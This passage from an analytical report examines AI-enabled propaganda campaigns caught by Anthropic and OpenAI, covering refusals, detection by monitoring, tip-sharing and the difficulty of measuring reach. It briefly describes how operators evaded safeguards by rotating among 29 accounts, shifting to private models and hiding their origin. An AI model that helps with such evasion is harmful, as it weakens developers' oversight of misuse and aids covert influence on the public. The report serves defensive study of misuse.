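Some refusals reduce harm without stopping the operation. When Claude would not name real people as militants, the operator in the Central African Republic used anonymous sources instead. The propaganda continued, but Claude did not help identify individuals for the security forces to act against. A test that only records whether a campaign went ahead would miss this benefit.

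Refusals may also push an operator to a private model, where no developer can observe the work. OpenAI learned about the campaign against Takaichi because the user came back. This drawback doesn't justify helping with propaganda to keep the propagandist under observation, but a developer that counts refusals as successes should remember that it often can't see what the user did next.

A refusal depends mostly on what the model can see in one conversation, while investigators monitoring use can compare many conversations, accounts and public posts. This helps with operations like the French agency's, whose individual articles looked fairly ordinary. The agency's websites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, and Anthropic traced the roughly 70 sites to one operator through their shared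 hosting.

Detection can be slow, however. The agency registered its websites in mid-2025, and Anthropic's report covers operations that the company stopped from December onwards, so the network had probably been running for several months. Anthropic says it stopped the operation early, before it could build a real audience, but the network had already produced nearly 9,000 articles.

Operators can also get around bans easily if new accounts are easy to open. The Bangladeshi operator rotated among 29 Claude accounts, partly to avoid detection. Anthropic expects the people behind that operation to try again and has built detectors based on their behavior. Someone who returns can easily use a new name and email address, but would have to change their whole workflow to escape these detectors.

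Tips from outside also help AI developers find misuse. Two of Anthropic's nine cases began with tips, one from OpenAI and one from researchers who track the Russian mercenary company Wagner. OpenAI began its investigation of the writer on African politics after a lead from Meta. Sharing evidence helps because social media companies can see accounts that behave alike, while AI developers can see the requests that produced the posts. It also helps against campaigns that use private models, because their posts still have to appear on a platform eventually.

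### Missing cases and uncertain reach

The companies' reports leave out operations that the companies failed to detect, and contain little about those that used only private models, which the companies normally cannot see. Olejnik wrote in 2025 that no confirmed state actor had run a significant operation with models on a company's servers, and reasoned that covert operators would avoid depending on an outsider. However, the 2026 reports describe several state-linked operators who did depend on an outside company. These operators may be a careless minority or typical.

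The cases are also a poor guide to any particular election. Russian state media spread false claims about Moldova's president before the country's vote in September 2025, and the Kenyan operator was preparing for an election in 2027. Anthropic does not tie any of its nine cases to the American midterm elections of November 2026, although the French agency's network did target the United States. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a covert Chinese network that campaigned against building American data centres. Data centres are a current political issue, but a campaign about them is not necessarily an attempt to change an election.

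Most of the operations that the companies caught seem to have reached few people. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* describes one whose operators told ChatGPT to hide any sign that they were Russian. Few of its posts got many views, and OpenAI placed it at the low end of Category 3. Anthropic found that material reached the most real people when state media distributed it through radio and television stations that already had an audience.

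One of OpenAI's cases shows how much distribution matters. A user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network with a large following, asked ChatGPT for seven posts in one prompt, and six accounts on X published one each. The most successful post got over 150,000 views from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least successful got 57 views from an account with 827. The texts were not identical, but they came from the same model and prompt, so the accounts probably explain most of the gap.

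The low reach of detected operations doesn't prove that models are useless to propagandists. Anthropic stopped some operations before they had time to find an audience, and the operations that blend in best are the hardest to detect. Anthropic also can't track content after it leaves Claude. The Turkish company's own software recorded millions of views and likes for one Malaysian official, but Anthropic could not verify these figures, which an operator selling fake engagement has an obvious reason to exaggerate.

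The Breakout Scale doesn't solve this problem, because it measures where content spreads more than how many people see it. OpenAI put an operation in Argentina at the low end of Category 4 because regional news sites had published some of its articles, even though its typical Facebook posts got fewer than ten reactions. The Rybar case was in Category 3, although one of its posts got 150,000 views.

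*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale works for campaigns meant to go viral but is less suitable for those that don't need wide exposure. The service with 100 personas was one of these. The impersonation of the Iranian activist is a more serious example. It was only in Category 2, but it didn't need a large audience because it targeted specific people. The operators sent a false news headline to more than 30 of his contacts and built psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran.

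Measuring uplift in the field would require comparing the same operation with and without a model. Schroeder and colleagues cite one study that comes close. Wack and colleagues (2025) studied a state-backed campaign that began using AI. The campaign published more articles afterwards, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility. The increase coincided with the use of AI, but something else, such as more money or staff, may also have contributed. The result does not show whether the extra articles changed anyone's mind.
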